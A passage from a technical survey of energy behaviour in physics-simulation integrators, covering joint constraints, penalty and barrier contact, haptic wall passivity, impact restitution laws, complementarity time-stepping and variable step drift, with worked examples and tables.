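RATTLE conserves energy exactly here only because the motion is so simple. In general the energy fluctuates, as with other symplectic methods. Hairer and colleagues simulated a particle on a unit sphere, attracted to a fixed point on it, with a large step of 0.07. The energy error stayed below 0.114 over very long times.

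McLachlan and colleagues point out that SHAKE and RATTLE are no longer well defined if one adds H = constant as another constraint to conserve energy exactly. One would expect this from the Ge–Marsden theorem.

### Exact energy with exact joints

The implicit midpoint rule can conserve energy and hold joints together, but it is less strict about velocities. For the rod,

|q₁|² − |q₀|² = (q₀ + q₁)·(q₁ − q₀) = 2h q̄·v̄,

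where q̄ and v̄ are averages over the step. If the program requires q̄·v̄ = 0, the length stays exact. The same argument works for any constraint that is at most quadratic in the coordinates.

Latussek and colleagues used this method in their port-Hamiltonian simulations. Their joints held to numerical precision, but the velocities at the ends of each step did not satisfy the constraint. For the rod without gravity, q₁·v₁ = −q₀·v₀, so a velocity error reverses sign at every step without shrinking.

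Their slider-crank mechanism, in which a rotating crank drives a sliding block, showed a similar problem. At h = 0.01 seconds the block's velocity developed small oscillations, and at 0.02 seconds they grew until the equation solver failed. A variant that also enforces the velocity constraint, based on a method by Gear, Gupta and Leimkuhler (GGL), ran without oscillations at both step sizes. It needs extra multipliers, which add unknowns to each step.

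### Joint coordinates or separate bodies

Joint coordinates prevent drift in machines whose links form a chain or a tree. If the links form a closed loop, the joint angles depend on one another, so the simulator usually cuts the loop at one joint and uses a constraint to hold that joint together, where drift can then return. Brüdigam and colleagues simulated chains of four-link loops. RigidBodyDynamics, a joint-coordinate simulator, failed with more than one loop, even at smaller time steps. MuJoCo could simulate the chain, but with default settings its loop constraints damped the motion heavily.

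When each body has its own coordinates, total linear momentum is the sum of each body's mass times its velocity, and equal and opposite joint impulses cannot change it. In joint coordinates, total momentum depends on all the angles and speeds, and an ordinary integrator conserves it only approximately.

Howell and colleagues compared two simulators, Dojo and MuJoCo, on a free-floating humanoid whose motors applied random torques for one second. Dojo, which represents each body separately, conserved linear and angular momentum to machine precision, and its energy fluctuated within bounds over the next 100 seconds. MuJoCo, which uses joint coordinates, drifted in both momentum and energy at every step size tested, from 0.001 to 0.1 seconds. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordinates, because Dojo also uses a variational integrator and MuJoCo doesn't. A variational integrator in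 joint coordinates also conserves momentum if its discrete Lagrangian stays the same when the whole system is translated or rotated.

A variational integrator can also prevent drift between separate bodies by requiring g = 0 at each new position. *Linear-Time Contact and Friction Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates using Variational Integrators* (2021) notes that no stabilization is then needed. Brüdigam and colleagues tested such a method on a double four-bar linkage, a standard benchmark in which the bars line up at times, making the constraints degenerate. At h = 0.01 seconds the energy error stayed bounded, while a variational GGL method accumulated energy error and followed an increasingly wrong path, even though its constraint errors were smaller. At h = 0.001 seconds the results were almost the same.

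Describing each body separately takes many more variables than using joint coordinates. Dojo's model of the Atlas humanoid uses 403 numbers to describe the state of its 31 bodies, although the robot has only 36 motorized joint motions. Solvers that exploit the pattern of connections between bodies avoid much of the computing time the extra variables would add. In Brüdigam and colleagues' timings, joint coordinates were faster for chains of hinges, which allow one motion each, but slower for chains of ball joints, which allow three. Their separate-body method also solved long chains to a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, where two variational integrators in joint coordinates failed.

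## Contact modelled as a stiff spring

Unlike a joint, which acts all the time, a contact begins and ends. The simplest way to simulate one, called penalty contact, is to let two bodies overlap slightly while a stiff spring pushes them apart. A body that lands on such a spring can leave faster than it arrived, because the simulator checks for overlap only once per time step.

If the bodies overlap by a depth x, the contact force is kx, where k is the stiffness; otherwise it is zero. This model tends to be unstable even with a damper added. MuJoCo's documentation attributes this partly to the fact that the contact force depends only on position and velocity, not on the other forces acting on the body. Each step therefore introduces an error that later steps have to correct.

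### One bounce with two outcomes

A 1 kg body approaches a wall at 1 m/s. The wall's stiffness is 15,000 N/m, and there is no gravity or friction. In the exact solution, the body sinks 8.2 mm into the wall and leaves at 1 m/s after 26 milliseconds of contact.

If we simulate the bounce using symplectic Euler with h = 0.01 s, the contact lasts between two and three steps. The outcome depends on where the body is at the last sample before it overlaps the wall. The table shows two cases. Negative depths are outside the wall, and negative velocities point away from it.

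| Sample | Depth, first case | Velocity, first case | Depth, second case | Velocity, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 mm | 1 m/s | −5 mm | 1 m/s |
| 1 | 10 mm | 1 m/s | 5 mm | 1 m/s |
| 2 | 5 mm | −0.5 m/s | 7.5 mm | 0.25 m/s |
| 3 | −7.5 mm | −1.25 m/s | −1.25 mm | −0.875 m/s |

In the first case, the body leaves at 1.25 m/s, with 56 percent more energy than it arrived with. In the second, it leaves at 0.875 m/s, with 23 percent less. Other starting positions give speeds between 0.80 and 1.25 m/s. If all starting positions are equally likely, a bounce adds about 7 percent to the energy on average.

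### Why the symplectic guarantee fails

Every step of this simulation still preserves area in the plane of position and momentum. But the argument for a nearby conserved energy fails, because it requires a smooth energy function and the contact force has a kink at the surface, where the stiffness jumps from 0 to k. The h² term in the series for the modified Hamiltonian contains that stiffness, so the modified energy jumps too.

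For a 1 kg body, we can calculate the resulting error exactly. In free flight, symplectic Euler conserves v². While the spring acts, it conserves v² + kx² − hkxv. Let x be the body's depth at the first sample inside the wall, and y its distance from the wall at the first sample outside again. Matching the two conserved quantities at entry and exit gives

v_out² − v_in² = k[y(hv_out − y) − x(hv_in − x)],

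where both speeds are positive. The entry can only remove energy and the exit can only add it. Each term vanishes if a sample falls exactly on the surface, but in general the two do not cancel. In the first case above, the entry term is zero and the exit adds 0.5625 to v².

For a body of mass m, neither term can exceed a fraction h²k/4m of the corresponding v², so halving the step cuts this limit to a quarter. At h = 0.001 s, the body gains or loses at most 0.4 percent of its kinetic energy in the bounce. But real materials are much stiffer than this wall. With a stiffness of 10⁷ N/m, roughly that of steel, keeping the error for a 1 kg body below 1 percent takes about 16,000 steps per second.

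*Energy-Controllable Time Integration for Elastodynamic Contact* (You, Zheng and Li, 2026) states that symplectic Euler conserves energy well in such a collision up to h²k/m = 4. That is the stability limit for a permanently attached spring, and it is too high for a bounce. The example above has h²k/m = 1.5. At h²k/m = 3.9, a body whose last free sample lies on the surface leaves at 2.9 times its arrival speed.

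### Passivity of a sampled wall

Engineers met the same problem in haptic displays, which are motorized handles that let a person feel simulated objects. A computer calculates the force of a virtual wall from the handle's position and, like a robot controller, holds that force constant until the next reading. Only the wall is sampled, because the handle and the hand are real.

*Passive Rendering of the Virtual Wall*, a thesis chapter, explains where the extra energy comes from. The force depends on the last position reading, which is too shallow as the handle moves into the wall and too deep as it moves out. The force is therefore too low on the way in and too high on the way out, so a person who pushes on the wall and lets go gets back more work than they put in. The wall also switches on and off late, because the handle crosses its surface between readings. The usual symptom is chatter,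 a vibration at 10 to 30 Hz as the handle repeatedly makes and breaks contact.

Colgate and Schenkel (1994), in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems*, worked out how much friction prevents this. Let K be the wall's stiffness, B the damping that the computer adds, b the physical damping in the mechanism and T the time between readings. The condition is

b > KT/2 + |B|.

Weir and Colgate's *Stability of Haptic Displays* derives how much friction is enough to offset the spurious energy from a wall without computed damping. Suppose the handle starts a period at depth x and moves a distance Δ. An ideal spring would absorb Kx·Δ + KΔ²/2, but the held force absorbs only Kx·Δ. The spurious energy is the difference, KΔ²/2, which is positive whether the handle moves in or out. At constant speed, the friction force is bΔ/T, so friction removes bΔ²/T, which is enough if b is at least KT/2. The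 same condition suffices if the speed varies, because friction then removes even more, and if the handle crosses the surface during the period, because the spurious energy is then no more than KΔ²/2.

Roberts, Moore and Colgate, in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound for a Class of Sampled-Data Systems*, supplied a missing step in the original proof and simplified the general condition. If H(z) describes how the computer turns position readings into force, the physical damping must satisfy

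b > Re[T·H(z)/(1 − z)], with z = e^(iωT),

at every frequency ω up to half the sampling rate. For a pure spring, H = K. The real part of 1/(1 − z) is always 1/2, which gives KT/2. A computed damper estimates velocity from the last two readings, so its force arrives late. At the highest frequency it pushes with the motion instead of against it, which adds B to the requirement. This is why computed damping cannot replace friction in the mechanism. The condition is exact for a spring that both pushes and pulls, and sufficient for a wall that only pushes.

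The 15,000 N/m wall, sampled every 0.01 s, would need 75 N·s/m of physical damping, which would slow a free 1 kg mass to 37 percent of its speed in 13 milliseconds. Without damping, a real 1 kg mass that is at the surface at one reading leaves the wall at 2.4 m/s, with 5.6 times its original energy. The gain is larger than with symplectic Euler because the force, held constant between readings, adds energy throughout the contact, not just at the exit.

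A delay makes the requirement stricter. The necessary damping triples if the force of a pure spring arrives one period late, according to Roberts and colleagues' formula. They also examined Tustin's approximation, a different velocity estimate. It seems to let computed damping replace friction, but any delay shorter than one period, however small, destroys passivity.

The same limit appears when a robot's controller simulates a virtual mass that touches a real, stiff object. According to *Force/Torque-Based Kinematic Adaptation for Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2026), the contact can inject energy at every step unless the virtual mass exceeds a minimum set by the contact stiffness and the control period. *A novel theory for sampled data system passivity* instead connects the physical and computed systems in a way that preserves passivity at any sampling time.

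### Adding damping to the contact

The haptic condition does not carry over directly to a pure simulation, because the body is computed too. Damping can still offset the energy gain. In the bounce above, if a damper parallel to the spring applies a force that depends on the velocity at the start of each step, a damping coefficient of 21 N·s/m is just enough to prevent a gain for every starting position.

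That damper also makes the contact less bouncy. In the exact motion, the body would leave at about 0.77 m/s, while in the simulation it leaves at anywhere from 0.67 to 1 m/s. The damping needed depends on the mass, the stiffness and the time step, so a value that works for one object may fail for a lighter one.

A simple damper also behaves unphysically, because its force jumps when contact begins and can pull the bodies together as they separate. Many engineering simulators instead use the Hunt–Crossley model, which multiplies the spring force by 1 − dv, where v is the separation speed and d sets the damping. They set the force to zero if this factor becomes negative. The damping force then grows from zero with the overlap, and the total contact force never pulls the bodies together.

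### Solving for the contact force

Implicit Euler calculates the spring force from the depth at the end of the step. The energy of a spring at a flat wall is convex, so the method never adds energy there, whatever the step size. But in this example the body leaves at only 0.22 m/s in the first case and 0.19 m/s in the second, with 5 and 3 percent of its energy. The loss depends on the time step rather than the material, which makes it hard to control. The program must also solve an equation at every step. MuJoCo's optional discrete integrator likewise solves for contact in discrete time to keep stiff elements stable.

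The trapezoidal rule, also called Crank–Nicolson, averages the forces at the two ends of the step. It preserves energy for a linear spring but not for contact, although Mekkattu, Michelis and Katzschmann (2025), in *SORS*, a simulator for soft robots, describe it as preserving energy without numerical artifacts. In our first case, the rule adds 17 percent to the energy. You et al. analysed the limit of a very stiff wall and found that three quarters of all starting positions lead to an energy gain. The rebound can be up to three times as fast as the approach, with nine times the energy.

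### Energy-conserving contact

A discrete gradient removes the energy error from the spring. The proof that it conserves energy uses only the spring energy at the start and end of each step, so it holds regardless of the kink or when contact begins. When the body starts 5 mm from the wall, one step takes it to a depth of 4.3 mm at 0.85 m/s, with exactly the right total energy. It eventually leaves at 1 m/s. As usual with this method, each step requires solving an equation, and timing errors are possible.

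In 1997, Laursen and Chawla developed a method for frictionless contact between deformable bodies that conserves energy, momentum and angular momentum. It requires the gap to stop closing while the contact force acts, rather than to be zero, so the force does no net work. They also gave a penalty version, which can lose energy when contacts change but cannot gain it. Because the gap condition controls the gap's rate of change, it does not remove an overlap that exists when the program first detects contact.

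### Barriers that prevent overlap

A barrier potential starts to push before the bodies touch, and its energy grows without limit as the gap closes. You and colleagues use the barrier from incremental potential contact (IPC). For a gap g smaller than a threshold d, its energy is

−κ(g/d − 1)² log(g/d),

where κ sets the strength. Near the threshold, this energy grows as the cube of the distance past it, so both the force and its stiffness start from zero. That removes the kink in the force. To keep the bodies apart, the program must also search the path of each step for collisions, so that it never jumps to the far side of an obstacle.

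The guarantee covers positions, not energy. You and colleagues found that, at very large steps, the trapezoidal rule added speed on this barrier much as it did on the spring. The barrier's smoothness helps only if the steps are small enough to resolve it. In their tests the barrier was 1 mm thick, while a ball that has fallen 1 m travels 37 mm in one step of 1/120 s.

### Different time steps for different contacts

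*Asynchronous contact mechanics*, introduced by Harmon and colleagues in 2009, builds a barrier from many layers of penalty springs. The layers become stiffer as the gap closes, and each has its own fixed time step, short enough for its stiffness. A variational integrator processes the updates in chronological order. The method prevents overlap, conserves momentum and keeps energy errors small, but hard collisions activate stiff layers that need very many updates. Kurtz and Castro (2025) point out in *CENIC* that the method does not control the accuracy of the computed path.

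### Choosing the step by the error

CENIC, Kurtz and Castro's integrator for robotics, computes each step twice, once as a whole and once as two halves, and estimates the error from the difference between the resulting positions. If the error exceeds a chosen tolerance, CENIC rejects the step and tries a shorter one. It finds the contact forces by solving a convex optimization problem, which it can do reliably at any step size.

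CENIC leaves velocity out of the comparison because velocities change so abruptly in an impact that including them would force very short steps. This choice made contact-rich simulations more than ten times faster, but it also means the tolerance does not directly limit the energy error. For example, a velocity error of 0.1 m/s shifts a body by only 0.1 mm in a step of 1 millisecond.

Kurtz and Castro measured the energy error at fixed step sizes by dropping a 0.1 kg ball from 1 m onto a contact with no damping. The ball bounced 11 times in 10 seconds. The energy loss was proportional to the step size with their first-order method and to the square of the step size with a second-order method. They still preferred the first-order method because the second-order one was less stable and took 5 to 20 times as long in a test with 20 stiff objects falling into a bin. In their view, robotics simulations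 rarely need strict energy conservation.

In a harder test, a robot emptied a bin of kitchen utensils onto a wire dish rack. With a tolerance of 10⁻³, CENIC ran at 3.4 times real time without visible artifacts such as objects passing through each other. With fixed steps, the same software needed h = 0.001 s to avoid these artifacts and ran at 0.21 times real time. CENIC does not guarantee that thin objects stay apart, and the authors recommend a tolerance slightly smaller than the smallest feature that matters.

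### Steering the energy towards a target

You and colleagues' A-search starts with an implicit Euler step, which gives a new position x₁ and a provisional velocity w. It keeps the position but changes the velocity to

v₁ = w + α(h/m)[∇U(x₁) − ∇U(x₀)],

where U is the potential energy. With α = 0 this is implicit Euler. With α = 1, a version called A-1, the velocity update uses the force at the old position. A-1 preserves area for linear springs and is stable for them at any step size. In the limit of a very stiff wall, it always returns a point mass at its original speed.

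A-search chooses α at every step to bring the total energy as close as possible to a target, which the user can hold constant or lower over time. This requires solving only a quadratic equation. Because the correction does not move the bodies, it preserves the barrier's guarantee against overlap. The program keeps α between 0 and 1.1, since large corrections could disturb other objects in the scene. During a stiff collision, this limit makes the energy dip for a step or two before it recovers.

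You et al. tested the method on elastic balls dropped from 1 m and simulated for 10 seconds. The trapezoidal rule became unstable immediately. BDF2, a second-order relative of implicit Euler that also uses the previous step, lost too much energy. A-search kept the balls bouncing with a step of 1/120 s, but took longer than BDF2 at the same step size.

| Ball | A-search, 1/120 s | BDF2, 1/120 s | BDF2, 1/600 s | BDF2, 1/3000 s |
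|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 75 s | 36 s | 138 s | 582 s |
| Medium | 68 s | 35 s | 164 s | 516 s |
| Stiff | 94 s | 37 s | 214 s | 658 s |

A simulation can have the right total energy and still get the rebound wrong. In another test, an elastic block hit a wall at 1 m/s. The stiffest block should rebound at almost the same speed, and with A-search it left at 0.999 m/s for h = 1/30 s. But at h = 1/300 s it left at only 0.788 m/s, slower than the 0.842 m/s with BDF2. You et al. attribute this to a resonance between the time step and the block's vibrations. A-search can also add vibrations near the frequency of its corrections, although these were usually too small to see.

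### Which methods rule out a gain

The next table applies the fixed-step methods to the original bounce. The damper is the one with 21 N·s/m.

| Method | Rebound, sample at surface | Rebound, sample 5 mm away | Can contact add energy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symplectic Euler | 1.25 m/s | 0.875 m/s | yes |
| Symplectic Euler with damper | 1.00 m/s | 0.78 m/s | not in this bounce |
| Implicit Euler | 0.22 m/s | 0.19 m/s | no, if the energy is convex |
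| Trapezoidal rule | 1.08 m/s | 0.99 m/s | yes |
| Discrete gradient | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s | no |
| A-1 | 1.02 m/s | 1.00 m/s | yes |
| A-search | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s | yes, but it corrects towards the target |

Laursen and Chawla's methods also rule out a gain in energy, provided the program solves their equations accurately. Shorter steps, asynchronous steps and CENIC only make the error small. The difference matters if a machine can repeat a contact thousands of times, as simulated soft robots did when they vibrated across the ground.

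The proof that implicit Euler never gains energy assumes that the energy is convex. This is true for a ball pressed into a flat wall, but not for a ball pressed into a round post, where the energy is shaped like a hill. You et al. report that implicit Euler almost always loses energy in practice even without convexity. Engines can also replace the spring with a collision law that changes the velocities instantaneously.

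## Impacts between rigid bodies

A collision law treats an impact as instantaneous. It holds the positions fixed and computes the velocities after the impact directly from those before it, without simulating compression and rebound as a contact spring does. This removes the stiff spring that would limit the time step. But the law must specify how strongly the bodies rebound, and the most widely used law can create energy when the contact has friction.

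### Three definitions of restitution

Let u⁻ and u⁺ be a machine's velocities before and after an impact, and M its mass matrix. The contact delivers impulses Λ, one along the surface normal and one along the surface, and the matrix W describes how they act on the machine:

M(u⁺ − u⁻) = WΛ.

The velocity of the contact point is γ = Wᵀu, so γ⁺ − γ⁻ = GΛ, with G = WᵀM⁻¹W. These equations do not determine the size of the impulse. A restitution law supplies the missing condition through a restitution coefficient e, usually between 0 (no rebound) and 1. Champneys and Várkonyi (2016), in *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics*, compare three such laws:

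- Newton's law reverses the normal velocity and multiplies it by e.
- Poisson's law divides the impact into compression, which lasts until the bodies stop approaching, and restitution. The normal impulse during restitution is e times the impulse during compression.
- Stronge's law uses the same two phases but compares work. The normal force gives back e² times the work that it absorbed during compression.

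All three give the same rebound for a ball that hits a wall head-on. They can differ when a slanted body hits a rough surface, because friction then changes the normal velocity as well as the sliding velocity.

### Kane's double pendulum

The best-known example of an energy gain is Thomas Kane's, in which a double pendulum made of two identical rods strikes a rough horizontal surface with its free end. Glocker reworked it in detail in *Energetic consistency conditions for standard impacts* (2012). Just before the impact, the tip approaches the surface at 0.268 m/s and slides along it at 0.534 m/s, and the pendulum has 0.278 joules of kinetic energy. With a restitution coefficient e = 0.5 and a friction coefficient of 0.5, Newton's law leaves it with 0.442 joules, 59 percent more. With e = 0.7, it ends with 0.767 joules.

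The change in kinetic energy is ½Λ·(γ⁺ + γ⁻), so we can calculate each impulse's share. For e = 0.5, the normal impulse removes 0.229 joules and the friction impulse adds 0.392. The friction impulse adds energy because it points in the direction the tip was already sliding. Newton's law with the usual friction conditions allows this because those conditions involve only the state after the impact. The tip ends with no sliding velocity and the friction impulse is less than half the normal impulse, so both conditions hold.

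Stronge's law avoids the error by following the sliding during the impact. At each moment, friction opposes the current direction of sliding, so it can only remove energy. If the normal force absorbs work A during compression, it then returns e²A, for a net loss of (1 − e²)A. The total energy therefore cannot rise when e is at most 1.

On Kane's pendulum, with the same coefficients, compression absorbs 0.061 joules. The tip stops sliding shortly after compression ends, but holding it still would take a friction coefficient of 0.62, so it begins to slide the other way. The impact ends when the normal force has returned a quarter of the energy absorbed in compression.

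| Law, with e = 0.5 | Normal impulse | Rebound speed | Work done by friction | Energy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | 3.41 N·s | 0.134 m/s | +0.392 J | 0.442 J |
| Poisson | 0.68 N·s | 0.085 m/s | −0.078 J | 0.152 J |
| Stronge | 0.71 N·s | 0.087 m/s | −0.078 J | 0.154 J |

Poisson's law also loses energy here, but sources disagree on whether it can add energy in other cases. Champneys and Várkonyi cite proofs that it never does, while Aghili (2021), in *Frictional Impacts in Multibody Systems*, cites work in which it can. Glocker (2014), in Part II of *Energetic consistency conditions for standard impacts*, proves that it never adds energy in frictionless systems, or in systems with friction if the coefficients are small or similar enough.

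Aghili keeps Newton's law but limits e and the friction coefficient, with different limits for sticking and sliding impacts. The paper's formula for the smallest friction coefficient that makes an impact stick is unreliable when normal and sliding motion are coupled, because it applies the restitution factor after the coupling matrix instead of before it. For Kane's pendulum, the formula gives 0.55, but calculating the coefficient directly from the impulses gives 0.43.

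A body can rebound faster than it approached without the impact creating energy. *Theory of the inelastic impact of elastic materials* reports that the ratio of normal rebound speed to normal approach speed can exceed 1 in oblique impacts. Champneys and Várkonyi describe how a slanted body can even bounce higher each time under Stronge's law with e below 1, because each impact converts some sliding motion into bouncing while the total energy falls.

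### Several contacts at once

Conservation of energy and momentum determines how two balls rebound from a head-on elastic collision, but not how three do. In Newton's cradle, suppose a ball arriving at speed 1 hits a line of two equal balls at rest. The familiar final velocities are 0, 0 and 1. Velocities of −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 give the same total energy and momentum, and a program that applies Newton's law of restitution to both contacts simultaneously produces these instead.

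Resolving contacts one at a time gives the familiar result in Newton's cradle but can break the symmetry of other collisions. In *Reflections on Simultaneous Impact*, Smith, Kaufman and colleagues contrast the cradle with Bernoulli's problem, in which a ball hits two touching balls symmetrically. The two should leave at equal speeds, but the ball treated first leaves at 0.87 times the incoming speed and the other at 0.43 times. Similarly, a box that lands flat can fly off at an angle.

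A third approach calculates every impulse from the original velocities and then applies them all at once. This preserves symmetry, but in Bernoulli's problem it delivers too much impulse and raises the energy by 75 percent. When Smith and colleagues simulated cubes, knots and bunnies this way, the energy soon exceeded the range of their plots.

Their own method, generalized reflections, applies the simultaneous law only to the contacts that are closing, then checks for newly closing contacts and repeats.

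| Method, elastic impact | Newton's cradle | Bernoulli's problem, speeds of struck balls | Energy in Bernoulli's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts simultaneously | −1/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.69 and 0.69 | unchanged |
| One contact at a time | 0, 0, 1 | 0.87 and 0.43 | unchanged |
| All impulses from old velocities | 0, 0, 1 | 0.87 and 0.87 | +75% |
| Generalized reflections | 0, 0, 1 | 0.69 and 0.69 | unchanged |

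The repeated calculation might never finish. For equal balls in a line, it must finish because each elastic collision swaps two velocities, and these swaps sort the velocities into order. Vouga, Smith and colleagues (2017) proved in *All's Well That Ends Well* that a broad class of frictionless elastic methods finishes except in certain detectable arrangements, such as a ball wedged between two parallel walls.

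Resolving inelastic collisions one at a time can go on forever. In the three-ball cradle, it never finishes in exact arithmetic if the coefficient of restitution e is below about 0.072, and that threshold rises towards 1 as more balls are added. Smith and colleagues avoid this by calculating a fully inelastic result and an elastic one, then taking a weighted average of the two velocities. The average cannot have more energy than the bodies had before the impact, because kinetic energy is a convex function of velocity.

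#### When a simultaneous law is safe

Glocker proved that Newton's impact law, applied to all contacts simultaneously, never adds energy if there is no friction and each coefficient of restitution is between 0 and 1, even in systems with ordinary joints. With friction, the law adds no energy if all the coefficients are equal, including the one for rebound along the surface. That tangential coefficient is normally zero, so setting them all equal usually means the bodies don't bounce at all.

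If the coefficients differ, a sufficient condition is

(e_max − e_min)/(1 − e_max·e_min) ≤ λ_min/λ_max,

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of G. For Kane's pendulum the right-hand side is 0.013, so with no tangential rebound the condition guarantees safety only for e up to 0.013. Larger values may still be safe, but they need a separate check.

Glocker's simplest counterexample has two equal masses connected by a one-way clutch, which lets them move apart but not together. One mass moves towards a wall at speed v while the other is at rest behind it. The coefficient of restitution e is 1 at the wall and 0 at the clutch. Under Newton's law, the first mass rebounds at speed v and the clutch makes the second move at v too, which doubles the energy. If the first mass rebounded before the clutch engaged, the two would share its momentum and move at v/2, with half the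 original energy. Glocker shows that a friction contact is equivalent to an arrangement of such clutches with limited holding force, so friction can cause the same problem.

### Time-stepping with complementarity

Stewart and Trinkle, and soon afterwards Anitescu and Potra, developed methods in the 1990s that do not locate impacts at all. A fixed time step calculates the total impulse from steady contact and impacts together:

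M(v₁ − v₀) = hf + Nλ + Dβ and q₁ = q₀ + hv₁.

Here f contains the applied forces, Nλ the normal impulses and Dβ the friction impulses. In Anitescu and Potra's version, every touching contact satisfies

λ ≥ 0, Nᵀv₁ ≥ 0 and λ·Nᵀv₁ = 0.

These are called complementarity conditions. They resemble those in contact-implicit planning but restrict the velocity instead of the gap, so the bodies cannot keep approaching and a separating contact receives no impulse. Friction takes the value within its limit that removes the most energy at the new velocity.

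The proof that these inelastic steps dissipate energy starts from an identity for the change in kinetic energy:

T₁ − T₀ = v₁·M(v₁ − v₀) − ½(v₁ − v₀)·M(v₁ − v₀).

Substituting the first equation of the step gives

T₁ − T₀ = hf·v₁ + λ·Nᵀv₁ + v₁·Dβ − ½(v₁ − v₀)·M(v₁ − v₀).

The first term is the work done by the applied forces over the displacement hv₁, which is exact for uniform gravity. The second is zero by complementarity. The third cannot be positive, because zero friction is always allowed and the chosen friction removes at least as much energy. The last cannot be positive either. The contacts therefore never add energy, regardless of their number or the step size. The proof assumes a constant mass matrix, so it does not cover the velocity-dependent terms of a robot in joint coordinates.

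Stewart and Trinkle's version constrains the gap at the end of the step instead of the velocity. If the gap at the start is φ₀, the second term becomes −λφ₀/h. This term removes energy when the bodies start apart but adds energy when they start overlapping. For example, a 1 kg body at rest, overlapping by 1 mm, leaves at 0.1 m/s when h = 0.01 s.

Impulses also help with the Painlevé paradox. If the friction coefficient exceeds 4/3, a uniform rod sliding on one end can be in a state where no finite contact force satisfies the laws of rigid bodies and friction, but an impulse can stop the sliding instantly. As Champneys and Várkonyi explain, Stewart used time-stepping to prove that a solution always exists, although it need not be unique.

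#### Approximate friction and approximate solvers

True friction has the same limit in every direction along a surface, so the allowed forces form a circle. Many programs replace the circle with a polygon to make the equations easier to solve. Howell and colleagues point out that the computed friction then tends to align with the polygon's corners instead of opposing the sliding.

If the friction polygon has four corners, on the x and y axes, friction acts only along x on a block sliding at 30 degrees to the x axis. The block's path curves until it is moving at 45 degrees. From then on, friction has only 71 percent of its correct strength, so the block slides 41 percent farther than it should over that part of the path. The energy proof still holds because the polygon includes zero friction.

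The proof can fail when the solver is approximate. If the solver leaves an impulse on a separating contact, λ·Nᵀv₁ is positive and may outweigh the losses, as in the 75 percent gain above. Approximations can also produce the wrong motion without adding energy. Kang and Hwangbo report in *SimBenchmark* that the complementarity models in the Open Dynamics Engine and DART failed to reproduce slipping under certain conditions. Both develop a competing engine, RaiSim.

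### Variational collision integrators

Fixed time steps blur the moment of impact, but a variational integrator can locate it. In 2003, Fetecau, Marsden, Ortiz and West did this by adding the impact time and position to the unknowns. Suppose the system touches the surface at position q̃ after a fraction α of the step. The discrete action for that step is

L_d(q₀, q̃, αh) + L_d(q̃, q₁, (1 − α)h).

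Making the discrete action stationary with respect to α requires the discrete energy, −∂L_d/∂h, to be the same before and after the impact. Making it stationary as q̃ moves along the surface conserves momentum in that direction. Together, these conditions give an elastic rebound. The 1 kg body that started 5 mm from the wall in the previous section would hit it halfway through a 0.01 s step and finish the step 5 mm away, still moving at 1 m/s.

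An impact divides the time step into two parts of irregular length. The argument that the integrator conserves a quantity close to the true energy assumes a fixed step, so it no longer applies to the whole run, even though no single impact adds energy. Friction and inelastic rebound also require additional laws.

Accumulating impacts are a more serious obstacle. A ball dropped from 1 m with e = 0.8 bounces infinitely many times within 3.6 seconds of first touching the floor. After about 30 bounces, each flight lasts less than a millisecond, and infinitely many bounces remain in the next 5 milliseconds. An integrator that locates every impact cannot get past the end of this sequence unless the program switches to a resting contact.

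Large scenes have too many impacts to process in order. When Smith and colleagues simulated dropping a million balls into a drum, the program handled an average of 1.2 million contacts per time step. The action principle also gives no unique answer when impacts are simultaneous. In *Variational Solutions to Simultaneous Collisions Between Multiple Rigid Bodies*, Seghete and Murphey resolve such impacts by relating the result to nearby motions in which the impacts happen one after another.

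### Adding no energy and predicting the right motion

Several rebounds can satisfy the energy limit. *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts (2019)* describes a box that slides along a rough floor into a smooth wall. The wall impact triggers another at the floor, and the final velocity depends on whether the program resolves them in sequence or simultaneously. The paper's model therefore lets the impacts proceed at any relative rate and calculates a set of possible results. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts (2021)* develops the same approach, which is useful for checking whether a robot stays stable under every possible result.

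Which of the possible results occurs depends on material properties that a rigid model leaves out. A very elastic rubber ball thrown under a table can hit the floor and the underside of the table and come back out. Glocker notes that a model without tangential rebound leaves the ball under the table, where a ping-pong ball would stay. Models with and without tangential rebound both satisfy the energy limit, but each is right for only one of the balls.

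In measurements on Newton's cradle, the first collision breaks up the line of balls instead of moving only the last one, because real balls have finite stiffness. Energy losses eventually make all the balls swing together. Ceanga and Hurmuzlu matched measured rebounds in chains of balls by adding another coefficient, which relates the impulses at neighbouring contacts. Glocker stresses that impact laws cannot be derived from the principles of mechanics and have to come from measurements, which are very hard to make for collisions in three dimensions.

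## Variable steps, unfinished solves and rounding error

The guarantees in the earlier sections assume that a program uses a fixed step size, solves each step's equations exactly and calculates with exact real numbers. In practice, programs often change the step size or stop solving once the answer is close enough, and they always round. Any of these can turn a bounded energy error into drift.

### Why choosing the step from the state causes drift

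The modified Hamiltonian that a symplectic integrator conserves depends on h. For a unit mass on a unit spring, Störmer–Verlet exactly conserves

p² + (1 − h²/4)q².

Suppose the program takes long steps h₁ while the mass moves outwards and short steps h₂ while it moves back. A mass that leaves the centre with momentum 1 turns round at q = 1/√(1 − h₁²/4). It returns to the centre with momentum √[(1 − h₂²/4)/(1 − h₁²/4)], which is more than 1.

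The mass's energy grows by 0.73 percent in every half oscillation if the program takes eight steps of 0.196 on the way out and sixteen of 0.098 on the way back. After 100 oscillations, the mass has 4.3 times its original energy, although both step sizes are far below the stability limit of 2. If the program repeated the outward steps in reverse order on the way back, the mass would return with exactly the momentum it started with.

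Limiting the step size cannot rule out this kind of growth. In *Variable Step Size Destabilizes the Störmer/Leapfrog/Verlet Method*, Skeel (1993) proved that however tightly we limit the size of the steps and the change from one step to the next, some sequence of steps within those limits makes Störmer–Verlet unstable on a spring. This instability doesn't fully explain the problems with variable steps, because Skeel points out that they also spoil the accuracy of the fourth-order Gauss method, which stays stable on a spring for any sequence of steps.

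The usual reason to vary the step is a planet on an elongated orbit, which needs short steps near the sun and can take long ones far away. A common rule sets the length of each step from the planet's position at the start of that step. This makes the steps too long as the planet approaches the sun, because each one starts slightly farther out than it ends, and too short as the planet moves away. The program therefore treats the two halves of the orbit differently, as in the spring example.

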